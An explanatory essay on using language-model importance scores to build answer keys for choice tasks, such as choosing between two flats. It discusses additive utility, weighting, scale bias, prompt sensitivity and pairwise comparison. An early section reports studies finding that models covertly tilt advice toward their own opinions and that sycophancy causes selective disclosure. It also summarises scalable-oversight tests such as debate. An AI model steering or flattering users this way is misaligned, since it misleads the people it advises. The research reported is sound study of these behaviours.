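# Choice tasks built from language-model importance ratings, and how far their answers can be trusted

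## Why researchers let a model decide which option is best

A choice task asks which of two or more options is better for a stated person or goal, such as which flat a tenant should rent or which policy would serve a town better. Researchers give these tasks to people and to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, to study advice, persuasion, the supervision of AI systems, or the models' own preferences. Many of these studies need an answer key, but questions like which flat to rent don't come with one, so a common shortcut is to have a language model make it. The model writes facts about each option and scores how much each fact should matter, and the researchers count the option with the highest total as correct.

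### Why a study of advice needs an answer key

An adviser can fail in ways that its users do not notice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly tilt their advice toward their own opinions, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds that sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user, leads it to disclose information selectively. Asking users whether they trusted the advice therefore doesn't help much. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites reviews that caution against this and compares people's decisions before and after the conversation. That is better, but people may have changed their minds for the worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which puts "right" in quotation marks when it mentions the right decision, has the same limit. It finds that AI advice makes people's choices converge, but they can converge on the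 worse option.

Summaries raise the same difficulty. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) judges a summary of a financial text by whether it preserves the decision that the full text implies. It also cites earlier work in which model-written content changed what people bought. Researchers can't say that such a change was harmful unless they know which purchase was better.

The need for a label marking the right answer is most explicit in research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways a weaker judge (a person or a smaller model) can supervise a stronger system. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. They drew 128 questions from each of nine existing collections, covering reading, mathematics, logic and college-level science among other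 things, cut the multiple-choice ones down to the right answer and one random wrong one, and counted how often the judge picked the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, instead measure how well a method rewards honesty. They take the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and subtract the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that. If the judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a lying agent with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Both measures need a label that marks one answer as true. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also warn that the methods that do well in their experiments may do well only in domains where such labels are available. That is a good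 reason to test oversight methods on everyday decisions as well, but those decisions lack such labels.

### Where answer keys come from, and where they stop

An answer key is easy to get for some tasks. Exam questions come with recorded answers, and programs can be run against tests. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses an optimisation solver to find the value of the best plan. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invent condo buyers with random preferences and define the right answer as the option with the highest weighted sum. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, get a defensible key even for the choice between two faulty programs, by checking a strong model's labels against hidden tests.

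Knowing the right answer lets experimenters draw conclusions they otherwise couldn't. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. One group got advice on all eight, while the other got advice on six and the AI abstained on the other two. Because the experimenters knew which options were better, they could make all the advice correct in both groups, and so could attribute a difference in acceptance to the abstentions rather than to bad advice.

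*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), which tests whether text a model happens to read can sway its decisions, uses both kinds of question. One part presents fifteen situations about housing, energy and work arrangements, each with two alternatives and a real Reddit passage supporting each alternative. The researchers can tell when a passage changes the model's choice, but not whether the change is a mistake. In another part, the model selects a product by stated criteria after reading reviews that praise or criticise only features outside those criteria, such as packaging and appearance. The correct product is the same whatever the reviews contain, so a switch away from it is a mistake. The researchers can be certain of this because they wrote the criteria into the question, but a tenant looking for a flat rarely has a list of criteria and a rule for trading them off.

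Researchers can also grade advice without deciding what the person should do. *The Severance Problem* (2026) uses thirty everyday questions, such as whether to go skydiving for a friend's birthday, and lists the considerations that a response to each must raise. Two or three of these are "decision-flip" claims, whose absence may make the response unsafe, and three to five more distinguish a personal answer from a generic one. Researchers can use these lists to score advice, but not to count good and bad decisions, because the lists don't identify the best option.

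### The shortcut, with two flats

In the shortcut, a generating model writes single-sentence statements, each giving a fact or feature of an option. A rating model then gives each statement an impact score, a number for how strongly the statement should affect the choice and in which direction. For a choice between two flats, the models might produce the following.

| Option | Statement | Impact score |
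|---|---|---|
| Flat A | Ten-minute walk to work | +4 |
| Flat A | Fourth floor without a lift | −2 |
| Flat A | Quiet street | +2 |
| Flat B | Rent 15% lower | +4 |
| Flat B | Forty-minute commute | −3 |
| Flat B | New kitchen | +2 |

The additive rule is to add up the scores of each option's statements and choose the option with the highest total. Flat A gets 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 and Flat B gets 4 − 3 + 2 = 3. Flat A is ahead by a margin of 1, so it is the reference answer, meaning the option that the benchmark counts as correct. The researchers can then show the statements without the scores to the model being tested, or to a person with an AI adviser, and record whether they choose A. The same model may write the statements, score them and take the test.

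The closest published method to this arithmetic is in Freedman and Toni's *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026). They describe pairs of drugs, policies or software packages by four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level, and keep only pairs in which each option is better than the other on at least one attribute. A model gives every attribute a decisiveness score between 0 and 1. The score counts as positive if the attribute favours option A, negative if it favours B and zero if the two are level, and a total of zero or more means A. Each score therefore applies to a difference between two options, whereas in the flat example it applies to a statement about one of them. The larger difference is that Freedman and Toni use the sum to study the model and don't grade answers against it. They deliberately chose vague objectives, such as the best five-year outcome for a community,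 to avoid implying that any option was the single correct one.

### What the shortcut buys

Researchers usually say they use language models as judges because models cost less than people. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) collected the reasons researchers give for this practice and found papers that recommend GPT-4 because it costs less than hiring crowd workers. Kenton and colleagues also replaced human judges with models to cut costs and speed up their experiments.

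A related reason to use a model is scale. In *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rate thousands of work tasks from a US government database on 35 features, from the need for supervision to the consequence of errors, each on a scale of 1 to 10. They then averaged the ratings in groups of five. A panel of experts would probably not complete that many ratings. They defend the model as a scalable and consistent alternative to experts, but concede that the reliability of such ratings is still a research question. Chehbouni and colleagues count scalability and low cost among four assumptions behind model judges, and argue that researchers have adopted these judges faster than they have scrutinized the four assumptions.

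A researcher who makes the tasks can also set their difficulty. Two flats with totals of 4 and 3 should make a harder task than two with totals of 7 and 3, and one extra statement, say a garden for Flat A at +3, turns the hard task into the easy one. The researcher can control what a reader must know as well. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses a model to write group problems that can be solved with all the facts together, but not with just the shared facts and any one hidden fact. The same model then writes down the correct answer.

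The last advantage is that the tasks are new. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 42.6% reuse data from existing ones. Reused questions are more likely to have been in a model's training data, and a model that has seen them may do well only because it remembers them. A pair of flats that a model has just invented carries much less of this risk. In the same review, 31.2% of the benchmarks included some items that a language model generated.

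### Three places where the scores do work

Tests of advice and oversight use the totals as an answer key. Studies of models' own preferences examine the scores themselves, or weights they infer from a model's behaviour. Examples include Freedman and Toni's work and *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), in which Gemini Flash 2.0 rates from 0 to 10 how likely it would be to hire a given freelancer for a given project. The researchers in the hiring study systematically vary the freelancers' profiles and use regression to estimate how much each characteristic affects the rating.

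The remaining use is grading, which involves no competing options but nearly the same arithmetic. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wanted to train models on medical and scientific questions, which often lack a single checkable answer, unlike mathematics or coding problems. For each question, a model writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one by importance. The researchers turn the labels into weights (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall), add the weights of the criteria that a response meets, and divide by the sum of all the weights. If there were one essential, one important and one optional criterion, a response that missed only the important one would score 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several models propose criteria independently and merges them into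 one weighted list.

The results of Gunjal and colleagues are more encouraging about machine-written criteria than about adding up weighted scores. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which physicians wrote grading criteria, a model trained with machine-written criteria scored 35.9%, against 34.8% for one trained with human-written criteria. The machine-written criteria did that well only when the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer; without one, the score fell to 32.0%. In these runs, a judge model read the criteria and gave a single overall mark instead of adding up scores. That method had the strongest results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums potentially brittle. Someone who builds an answer key for a choice between flats has no reference answer to show the generating model, and relies on a weighted sum.

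### What "correct" can mean

In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. If the rating model scores the missing lift at −2 today and −5 tomorrow, the score is unreliable. Chehbouni and colleagues connect reliability with random error and validity with systematic error, which repetition does not reveal.

A measurement has construct validity if it captures the concept it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. Intelligence is a construct, and so is the importance of a lift. Suppose the rating model returns −2 for the stairs a hundred times in a row. The score is perfectly reliable, but if the tenant has a bad knee and the stairs should score −4, it is also wrong. Flat A's total should then be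 2, so the key gives the wrong flat every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out more generally that a benchmark can reproduce the same score and still miss much of what it should measure. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed presented any evidence of construct validity.

Ground truth is information that comes from direct observation or measurement rather than inference. Whether a program passes a test is one example. An impact score is an inference, and so is the sum of six impact scores, even if a dataset lists that sum as the answer. For the flats, it is unclear what the observation would be, because the tenant cannot spend the same year in both.

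So a researcher who writes "the correct answer is A" may be claiming any of three things.

The most modest claim is that this model would choose A, which researchers can check by asking it. *Advising or Convincing?* gets at a model's own opinion this way, by describing two positions, varying which comes first, and asking which one the model would take if it had to pick. A model's scores and its choices can still disagree. Freedman and Toni fitted a statistical model to each language model's earlier choices and used it to predict new ones. The sum of the scores agreed with the prediction in 76.7% of cases overall, compared with about 50% by chance, and agreement ranged from 52.2% to 87.6% depending on the language model and the subject. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the predictions, which matched the models' actual choices 80.4% of the time.

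A stronger claim is that people would choose A. Testing it requires asking people, and someone has to decide which people to ask. There is already some reason to doubt the claim, because *When Summaries Distort Decisions* cites a 2025 finding that what language models treat as salient in a text aligns only weakly with human judgment.

The strongest claim is that A is actually better for this tenant. Suppose she works from home. The walk to work and the commute both drop to zero, so Flat A totals 0, Flat B totals 6, and the answer changes from A to B by a wide margin. The model might still choose A, and so might most people shown the six statements, but that would not make A the better flat for her.

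Researchers could use the same six numbers to study a model's preferences, which requires only the most modest of the three claims, or to test whether an adviser leads people to better decisions, which requires the boldest. They therefore need to know which of the claims the numbers can support.

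## What an impact score is supposed to measure

Suppose that both flats cost £1,000 a month and that the rating model gives the statement "The rent is £1,000 a month" a score of +4. As a measure of what the statement contributes to this choice, the score should be 0, because the statement gives the tenant no reason to prefer one flat to the other. A +4 might still be reasonable as a measure of how important rent is in general, since the tenant may care about it more than anything else. The statement is also relevant, because the tenant should know the rent before signing a lease, and it may persuade a reader who thinks £1,000 is cheap.

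A single score can stand for four different things. The first is the weight of an attribute such as rent, which is how much it matters to the person. The second is a statement's contribution, which is the weight times the difference between the options on that attribute. The third is the statement's persuasive power, or how far it moves someone who reads it, and the fourth is whether it is relevant to the decision at all. The additive rule works only with contributions. But "important" can describe all four, so asking a model how important a statement is doesn't specify which one to rate. This ambiguity is most harmful in studies of persuasion. If the scores measure persuasive power, researchers will count people as choosing well whenever the most persuasive statements sway them.

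### The formula behind the additive rule

Adding up scores is an old method. It comes from multi-attribute utility theory, and *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, dates the first complete account to a 1976 book by Keeney and Raiffa. The theory gives an option x the total

U(x) = Σ wⱼ · vⱼ(x)

where j runs over the attributes (rent, commute, noise and so on), vⱼ(x) is how good the option is on attribute j, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and wⱼ is the weight of that attribute. Subtract the total for Flat B from the total for Flat A, and each attribute leaves one term, wⱼ · (vⱼ(A) − vⱼ(B)). That term is the contribution.

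Morton (2017) explains in *Multiattribute value elicitation* why numbers for values are harder to establish than probabilities. Half of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 50% chance will happen, and anyone can count them. Values start from preferences, which only rank things, so to get numbers analysts have to assume that people also have strengths of preference. On a hot day someone may slightly prefer iced tea to iced coffee and strongly prefer either to no drink. An observer can see which drink she takes but not how strongly she prefers it. Impact scores are calibrated if they match these strengths, so that a +4 counts for twice as much as a +2, but no single choice can show whether they do.

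### Why "how important is price?" has no answer

Morton calls questions about the bare importance of a criterion "meaningless", even though people answer them readily. His example is whether saving money matters more than saving lives, which nobody can answer without knowing how much money and how many lives. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a UK government guide, makes the same point with the example of a family buying a car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should have very little weight in choosing between them, even if it sounds like the most important criterion.

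Suppose each extra pound of rent matters equally to a tenant, and the worst rent on offer scores 0 and the best scores 100. If the rents are £1,000 and £850, the tenant might give rent a weight of 60. If they are £1,000 and £990, the same 100 points cover £10 instead of £150, so the weight has to fall to a fifteenth of 60, which is 4, even though the tenant's attitude to money hasn't changed.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows what happens when an attribute's weight isn't lowered to reflect a narrow range. A buyer is choosing between an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900. The Accord has the best fuel economy, performance and style. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and the other three attributes 0.1 each. When the range of each attribute is stretched to a scale from 0 to 10, the Cavalier beats the Accord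 by 7 points to 3 because it is $200 cheaper. When the weights take full account of the ranges, the weight on price drops to about 0.18 and the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

The standard remedy is swing weighting, in which people judge a change from the worst level on offer to the best. In Morton's example, a buyer starts with a house that costs £220,000, lies in the outermost zone, has no character and measures 500 square feet, the worst level of each attribute. She ranks four possible changes, which are cutting the price to £120,000, moving the house to the centre, giving it character and enlarging it to 700 square feet. She then values each change as a fraction of her favourite, giving price 1, location 0.85, size 0.5 and character 0.3. Another method is to raise the price of the cheap, small house until the buyer no longer prefers it to the large, expensive one, and to calculate the weight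 of size from that price.

Parnell and Trainor (2009) note that many analysts skip all this and ask about importance alone. Swing weighting only partly fixes the problem. Monat reports how closely people adjust their weights to the range, on an index where 0 means not at all and 1 means exactly as the theory requires. In experiments by Fischer (1995), direct ratings of importance reached 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and weights from trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. In the example of the three cars, the weights Monat lists for 0.62 still rank the Cavalier above the Accord, by 5.07 to 4.94.

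Monat would rather keep importance weights and fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the buyer can imagine, so that a $200 difference looks small from the start. *Multi-criteria analysis* counters that such scales require extra judgements about the extremes, make good weights harder to construct, and shouldn't change the ranking if people do everything correctly. But people fail to meet that last condition. Fixed scales also suit impact scores better than they suit a single house purchase, because researchers may reuse a statement and its score in many pairs.

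### The additive rule and the two flats

In the previous section's example, Flat A got +4 for a ten-minute walk to work and Flat B got −3 for a forty-minute commute. Both scores concern the same half-hour difference. Whether the rule counts it twice depends on what the rating model compared each journey with. If it used an ordinary journey of, say, twenty-five minutes, the +4 and the −3 are two parts of the difference, and adding them is correct. If it compared the two flats with each other, each score already covers the whole half hour, and the rule should drop one of them. Flat B then wins, by 6 to 4 without the −3 or by 3 to 0 without the +4, so Flat A was the reference answer only because the rule counted the half hour twice.

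A generating model can easily make this worse by adding that Flat A saves on bus fares and leaves more time in the evening, which both follow from the short walk. Morton's rule is that criteria should not duplicate one another. The UK guide cautions that two criteria whose scores rise and fall together may still be separate, and that analysts should drop one only if there is a clear causal link. Freedman and Toni's method avoids the problem because each score already covers both options.

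The missing lift raises a different problem. A score of −2 may be fair for a tenant who doesn't mind stairs, but a wheelchair user can't live on the fourth floor without a lift. A larger penalty wouldn't solve this, because under the additive rule enough advantages can make up for any drawback. At −10, Flat A would lose to Flat B, but enough pleasant statements about a garden, a balcony and the neighbours would put it back ahead. The UK guide avoids this problem by dropping options that fall below a minimum standard before weighing the rest.

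The formula can also be wrong when one attribute changes the value of another. A rent cut from £1,000 to £850 adds the weight of rent times the rise in its score, regardless of safety. The cut therefore adds the same amount in a safe building as in one where the tenant is afraid to come home at night. If she would never feel able to live in the unsafe building, though, the saving is worth little to her there.

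Preferential independence requires that a person can judge how good an option is on one attribute without knowing how it does on the others. Morton gives several ways for it to fail. A buyer who gets a house cheaply can afford to throw parties in the extra space, but if she has spent all her money on the house, the same space just gives her more to clean. A buyer who wants exercise may value a nearby park or swimming pool, but once she has one, the other adds little. Independence fails more starkly for length and quality of life. Health economists multiply the two instead of adding them, because perfect health for zero years is worth nothing, and a sum would still give points for the health.

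Some failures are easy to fix. Analysts can replace the park and the pool with one attribute, facilities for exercise. They can also listen for the words "it depends", which the UK guide treats as a sign that the value of one criterion depends on another. A rating model that sees one statement at a time can't give that answer. One that sees the whole pair can lower the score for cheap rent in an unsafe building, but researchers can't then reuse that score for another pair.

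### Dawes's defence of crude weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the best argument against worrying much about impact scores. It compares formulas whose weights are fitted to the outcome with "improper" ones, whose weights are set by intuition, at random, or all equal. In one example, 80 graduate students predicted the grades of 90 first-year students from ten facts about each, such as test scores and peer ratings. On average, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades. Formulas with random weights, in which only the plus and minus signs were chosen sensibly, averaged 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 that fitted weights achieved on students outside the sample used for fitting.

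Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing which facts to look at and whether each one counts for or against, but bad at combining them. Moving the weights somewhat away from their best values makes little difference to the result, which he calls a "flat maximum". If that holds for impact scores, a rating model mainly needs to get the signs right.

Each of the two flats has two advantages and one drawback. If every statement counts as +1 or −1, both flats total 1, so only the sizes of the scores can separate them.

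One of the conditions Dawes gives for his result is that the predictors aren't negatively correlated. If X and Y are unrelated, the formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y give scores that correlate at 0.80, so it hardly matters which one a researcher uses. But if Y falls by exactly as much as X rises, the two formulas rank the options in opposite orders.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that the attributes in real decisions tend to be negatively correlated. A flat that is cheapest, closest and quietest is an easy choice. Once every option that another option equals or beats on all attributes is removed, the remaining options tend to offer more of one good thing and less of another. McClelland calculates how this affects equal weighting when there are two attributes and one truly matters three times as much as the other. If the attributes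 are uncorrelated, totals from equal weights correlate 0.89 with the true totals. If the attributes correlate at −0.93, which he considers typical of a moderate trade-off, that figure falls to about 0.35, so the equal-weight totals account for only 12.4% of the variation in the true totals.

Scores can correlate highly with the true values and still put the wrong option first. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, show this with eight imaginary cars and four attributes. Four of the cars are each no better than some other car on any attribute, and removing them changes the correlation between two of the attributes from 0.06 to −0.89. For a buyer whose true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the car with the highest equal-weight total is then worth 17.3% less than the best one, even though the equal-weight totals correlate 0.90 with the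 totals from her true weights.

Dawes and McClelland even read the same case differently. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the city was divided over whether to prioritize stopping an attacker or avoiding serious injury. Researchers had experts rate the bullets, weighted the criteria equally because policymakers couldn't agree on weights, and found a bullet that beat the existing one on both counts. Everyone accepted it, and Dawes presents the case as a success for simple addition. McClelland points out that only three of the 80 bullets could rank first under any weights. For someone who put 70% of the weight on stopping power, the bullet selected by equal weights would provide only 65% of the available value. Equal weights helped the city reach a compromise that was better than what it had, but they didn't identify the best bullet for a person with definite priorities,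 as an answer key must.

Researchers who build choice tasks usually want trade-offs, as Freedman and Toni did, because a pair in which one flat is better in every respect tests very little. Dawes's result is weakest for tasks with trade-offs. Still, according to McClelland, weights in the right order usually lead to an option nearly as good as the best, even if their sizes are well off. That is good enough for a tenant, but a benchmark has one reference answer. If the scores narrowly favour the second-best flat, everyone who chooses the best one is marked wrong.

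### People's own ratings are an uncertain target

Asking people how much each thing matters to them is a natural but imperfect way to check the model's scores, because people's ratings have problems too.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated from 0 to 100 how important seven attributes of AI answers were to them. The same people then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8, while reflecting the person's own values averaged only 54.2. The top three averages are so close to each other and to the maximum that little can be learned from them about which attribute a person would give up for another. Thirty-three people gave all seven attributes the same rating. The survey asked about importance in general and specified no range, so the theory gives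 no reason to expect the ratings to be more informative about such trade-offs.

People gave higher ratings to longer answers, though the survey had never asked about length. Among answers to the same question, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points out of 100, a larger difference than for any other feature the researchers measured. People who called an attribute more important also did not clearly give more weight to the textual feature the researchers had chosen to represent it.

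Still, when Chen and colleagues measured an attribute by how other participants perceived each model, people who had stated it as a priority did favour the models that others saw as strong on it. The textual features may have been poor measures of the attributes. For instance, the researchers measured factuality by the density of numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer. For length, concrete remarks were more informative than the general ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later.

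*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people's choices or their written instructions better predict their later choices. Its 267 participants chose between money lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was given a participant's choices, another was given the instructions, and both predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy given the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy given the instructions 71%, compared with 65% for a copy given no information about the participant. Choices led to more accurate predictions for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

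The three-point gap is small, and with 13 questions a single lucky guess changes a person's result by almost eight points, so some of the individual differences must be noise. The gap arose because many participants couldn't put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing a participant's choices, accuracy rose to 73%, so written instructions could convey preferences about as well as choices could. Participants also had little idea which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate agent, which isn't reliably better than chance.

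If a rating model gives a short commute +4 and a tenant says it deserves +2, the tenant could be wrong, because her choices might support the model's score.

### What a rating prompt has to specify

People can give the same reason different weights, so the prompt has to describe the person. Bhatia (2023), in *Exploring Source of Variance in Decision Making with Large Language Models*, had a language model write reasons for and against everyday risks, such as leaving children at home during an errand. Using the same reasons for everyone, he then fitted separate weights for each of 150 people to their own ratings of those risks. For risks left out of the fitting, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with people's actual answers.

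The prompt also has to give the goal, because a quiet street should score differently for a tenant saving for a deposit than for one recovering from burnout. It has to name the options being compared, or at least a baseline, or the half hour may be counted twice. It also has to give the range, since "The rent is £850", unlike "Rent 15% lower", doesn't state a difference.

For the flats, such a prompt might read: "A tenant who walks without difficulty and goes to the office five days a week wants to keep her costs down for the next two years. Flat A is ten minutes from her office and Flat B is forty. The rent is £1,000 for A and £850 for B. If saving the £150 is worth 100 points to her, how many points is the shorter journey worth?" An answer of 50 means that she would pay about £75 a month for the shorter journey, if each pound matters equally to her. Unlike a bare +4, this is a claim that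 a tenant can disagree with.

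## How models are asked for scores, and what the numbers are worth

The question about the £150 works for one pair of flats, but a researcher with thousands of statements to score needs a prompt that suits all of them. Researchers usually have the model give each statement a number. They can also have it pick a label, compare two statements, or choose a flat, and then work out the weights from its answers.

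### A number for each statement

A direct prompt might read: "A tenant who goes to the office five days a week is choosing between the two flats below. Flat A is half an hour closer to her office. On a scale from 0 to 10, how much should this affect her choice?" The researcher then adds a plus or minus sign to the score, depending on which flat the fact favours.

Models do not always rate what the prompt specifies. In the study by Freedman and Toni, an attribute on which both options had the same level should have scored 0 on the scale from 0 to 1. Three of the eight model settings almost always gave 0. Three others gave a positive score about 88% of the time, averaging around 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for attributes that did differ. Those models were partly rating how important the attribute is in general, which is the same mistake as giving +4 to a rent that both flats share. The mistake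 did not affect the totals because Freedman and Toni multiplied every tied attribute's score by zero, a safeguard that is missing when a researcher scores statements one at a time.

Scores also bunch in part of the scale. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a judge model gave the maximum of 5 in 78.9% of its ratings on a five-point scale. When the researchers changed the end points, the most common score was 4.6 on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, and 7.0 on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. Converted to a range from 0 to 100, the most common scores on the three scales were 100, 90 and 80. No one would use these last two scales in practice, but the result suggests that the model picks familiar numbers near the top instead of judging how far along the scale an answer belongs.

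Other models' scores cluster at different points on the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined judges built on Jev, a model that specialises in structured choices. People put 25.4% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5, but none of these judges put more than 9.3% of its ratings for any trait there. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites studies in which scores cluster in the middle of the scale. No single correction will therefore suit every rating model.

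*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores bunched near the top of the scale often tie. If the shorter journey and the lower rent both score 9, a researcher can't tell which matters more. But a narrow spread is not always a mistake. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, the scores averaged 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and all fell between 3 and 9. The researchers had made every freelancer at least minimally suitable for the project, which explains the lack of very low scores. They attributed the lack of 10s to the model's caution.

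A model that scores all the statements in one answer may also anchor on the scores it has already given. The lift might get an 8 if it follows a 9 for the journey, but a 5 if it comes first. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of anchoring from a 2024 study by Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara. Scoring each statement in a separate conversation prevents anchoring, but then the model has no other statements to compare with. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) includes a test in which models estimate four related probabilities, either in separate calls or in a single call. The paper finds overall that collecting several estimates doesn't reduce bias in every case. Shuffling the statements between runs and averaging the scores at least stops the order from always favouring the same statement.

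### Labels

A researcher can replace the numerical scale with words, as in "Is the half-hour shorter journey essential, important, optional or irrelevant to this tenant's choice?" This avoids the choice between a 7 and an 8, but someone still has to turn the words into numbers before adding them up.

Gunjal and colleagues used values of 1.0 for essential facts and 0.7 for important ones, so two important facts outweigh one essential fact by 1.4 to 1.0. If "important" were worth 0.45, the essential fact would outweigh them by 1.0 to 0.9. The additive rule depends on how far apart the facts are in importance. The model's labels are ordinal, meaning they only put the facts in order, so they give no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.45.

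Numbers from a model can be ordinal too. If a model scores the journey 8 and the lift 4, the scores may show only that the journey matters more, but the sum counts it as exactly twice as important.

### Repeated answers and token probabilities

Language models usually draw their answers at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can return a 4 and then a 5. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* collected ten ratings of each text and found that at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. Some tasks produce much steadier answers. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, the model scored each freelancer-project match three times. The scores differed for only 2.48% of matches, and never by more than one point.

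The obvious remedy is to send the direct prompt ten times and average the scores. A cheaper one is to read the average off the model's own probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, find the token that settles the answer and compute

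b(j) = P(j) / Σ P(k)

where P(j) is the probability of answer j at that point and k runs over all the permitted answers. Dividing by the sum removes any probability that went to other words. They apply this to choices, but the arithmetic is the same for scores. Suppose the prompt ends with "Reply with one digit" and the model gives probabilities of 0.27 to "3", 0.45 to "4" and 0.18 to "5", with the remaining 0.10 on tokens that aren't scores. Dividing by 0.90 gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the average score is 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.9.

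Sun and Zhang prove that, if the model samples in proportion to its probabilities, this average converges to the same value as the average of repeated answers and needs no more runs to do so. They tested how much it reduces the number of runs by having GPT-4o choose between two brands of nappies 1,000 times at each of 16 prices. To estimate the model's sensitivity to price within 10%, with 95% confidence, they needed 5 runs per price using the probabilities and 93 using the choices. The reduction was smaller with GPT-5.2, a newer model, where using the choices took about six times as many runs.

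Asking the model to state its own probabilities is no substitute for measuring them. When Sun and Zhang tried it, the stated probabilities differed markedly from those implied by the model's choices. Users of closed models may have little choice but to sample repeatedly, because many companies show few or no token probabilities.

### Dependence on order and wording

Averaging a hundred answers to the same prompt doesn't remove the effect of that prompt's exact text. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models to choose between a flight that costs $200 and takes five hours and one that costs $350 and takes two. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding five blank lines lowered another model's from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi selected these cases as illustrations,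 so they don't show the typical size of the effect.

Mohammadi tested the effect of the word "only", as in "costs only $200", more systematically. Adding it to the original question made one of the models more likely to choose the cheaper flight. Mohammadi then rewrote the question in 1,024 ways that all meant the same thing. Adding "only" made that model more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and made no difference in the other 248. Testing a single version could therefore have shown either effect.

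Repeating one prompt can't reveal this problem because the text never changes. It is better to divide the same number of calls among prompts that vary the wording, the order of the statements and the order of the flats. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) adds a useful check, which is to reverse the scale so that 10 means "irrelevant" instead of "decisive". The researchers then convert the reversed scores back and compare them with the originals. If the two sets differ more than repeated scores on an unchanged scale differ from one another, the model is responding to the digits as well as to what they stand for.

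### Comparing two statements at a time

In pairwise comparison, the model says which of two considerations matters more instead of giving each a number. Suppose a tenant is choosing between Flat A, which is half an hour closer to her office, and Flat C, which has a lift and a quieter street. The prompt might read: "Which should count for more in this tenant's choice, that Flat A is half an hour closer to her office or that Flat C has a lift? Answer first, second or neither."

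Yang and colleagues turn such answers into weights. They designed the method for the criteria that judges use to grade AI responses, but it works the same way for facts about flats. The model compares every pair twice, once in each order, and a fact wins only if the model picks it both times. The researchers enter each win in a table as a fixed ratio, here 2, each loss as ½ and everything else as 1. Suppose the model first answers that the journey matters more than the lift, the lift more than the street, and the street more than the journey.

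| | Journey | Lift | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey | 1 | 2 | ½ |
| Lift | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Street | 2 | ½ | 1 |

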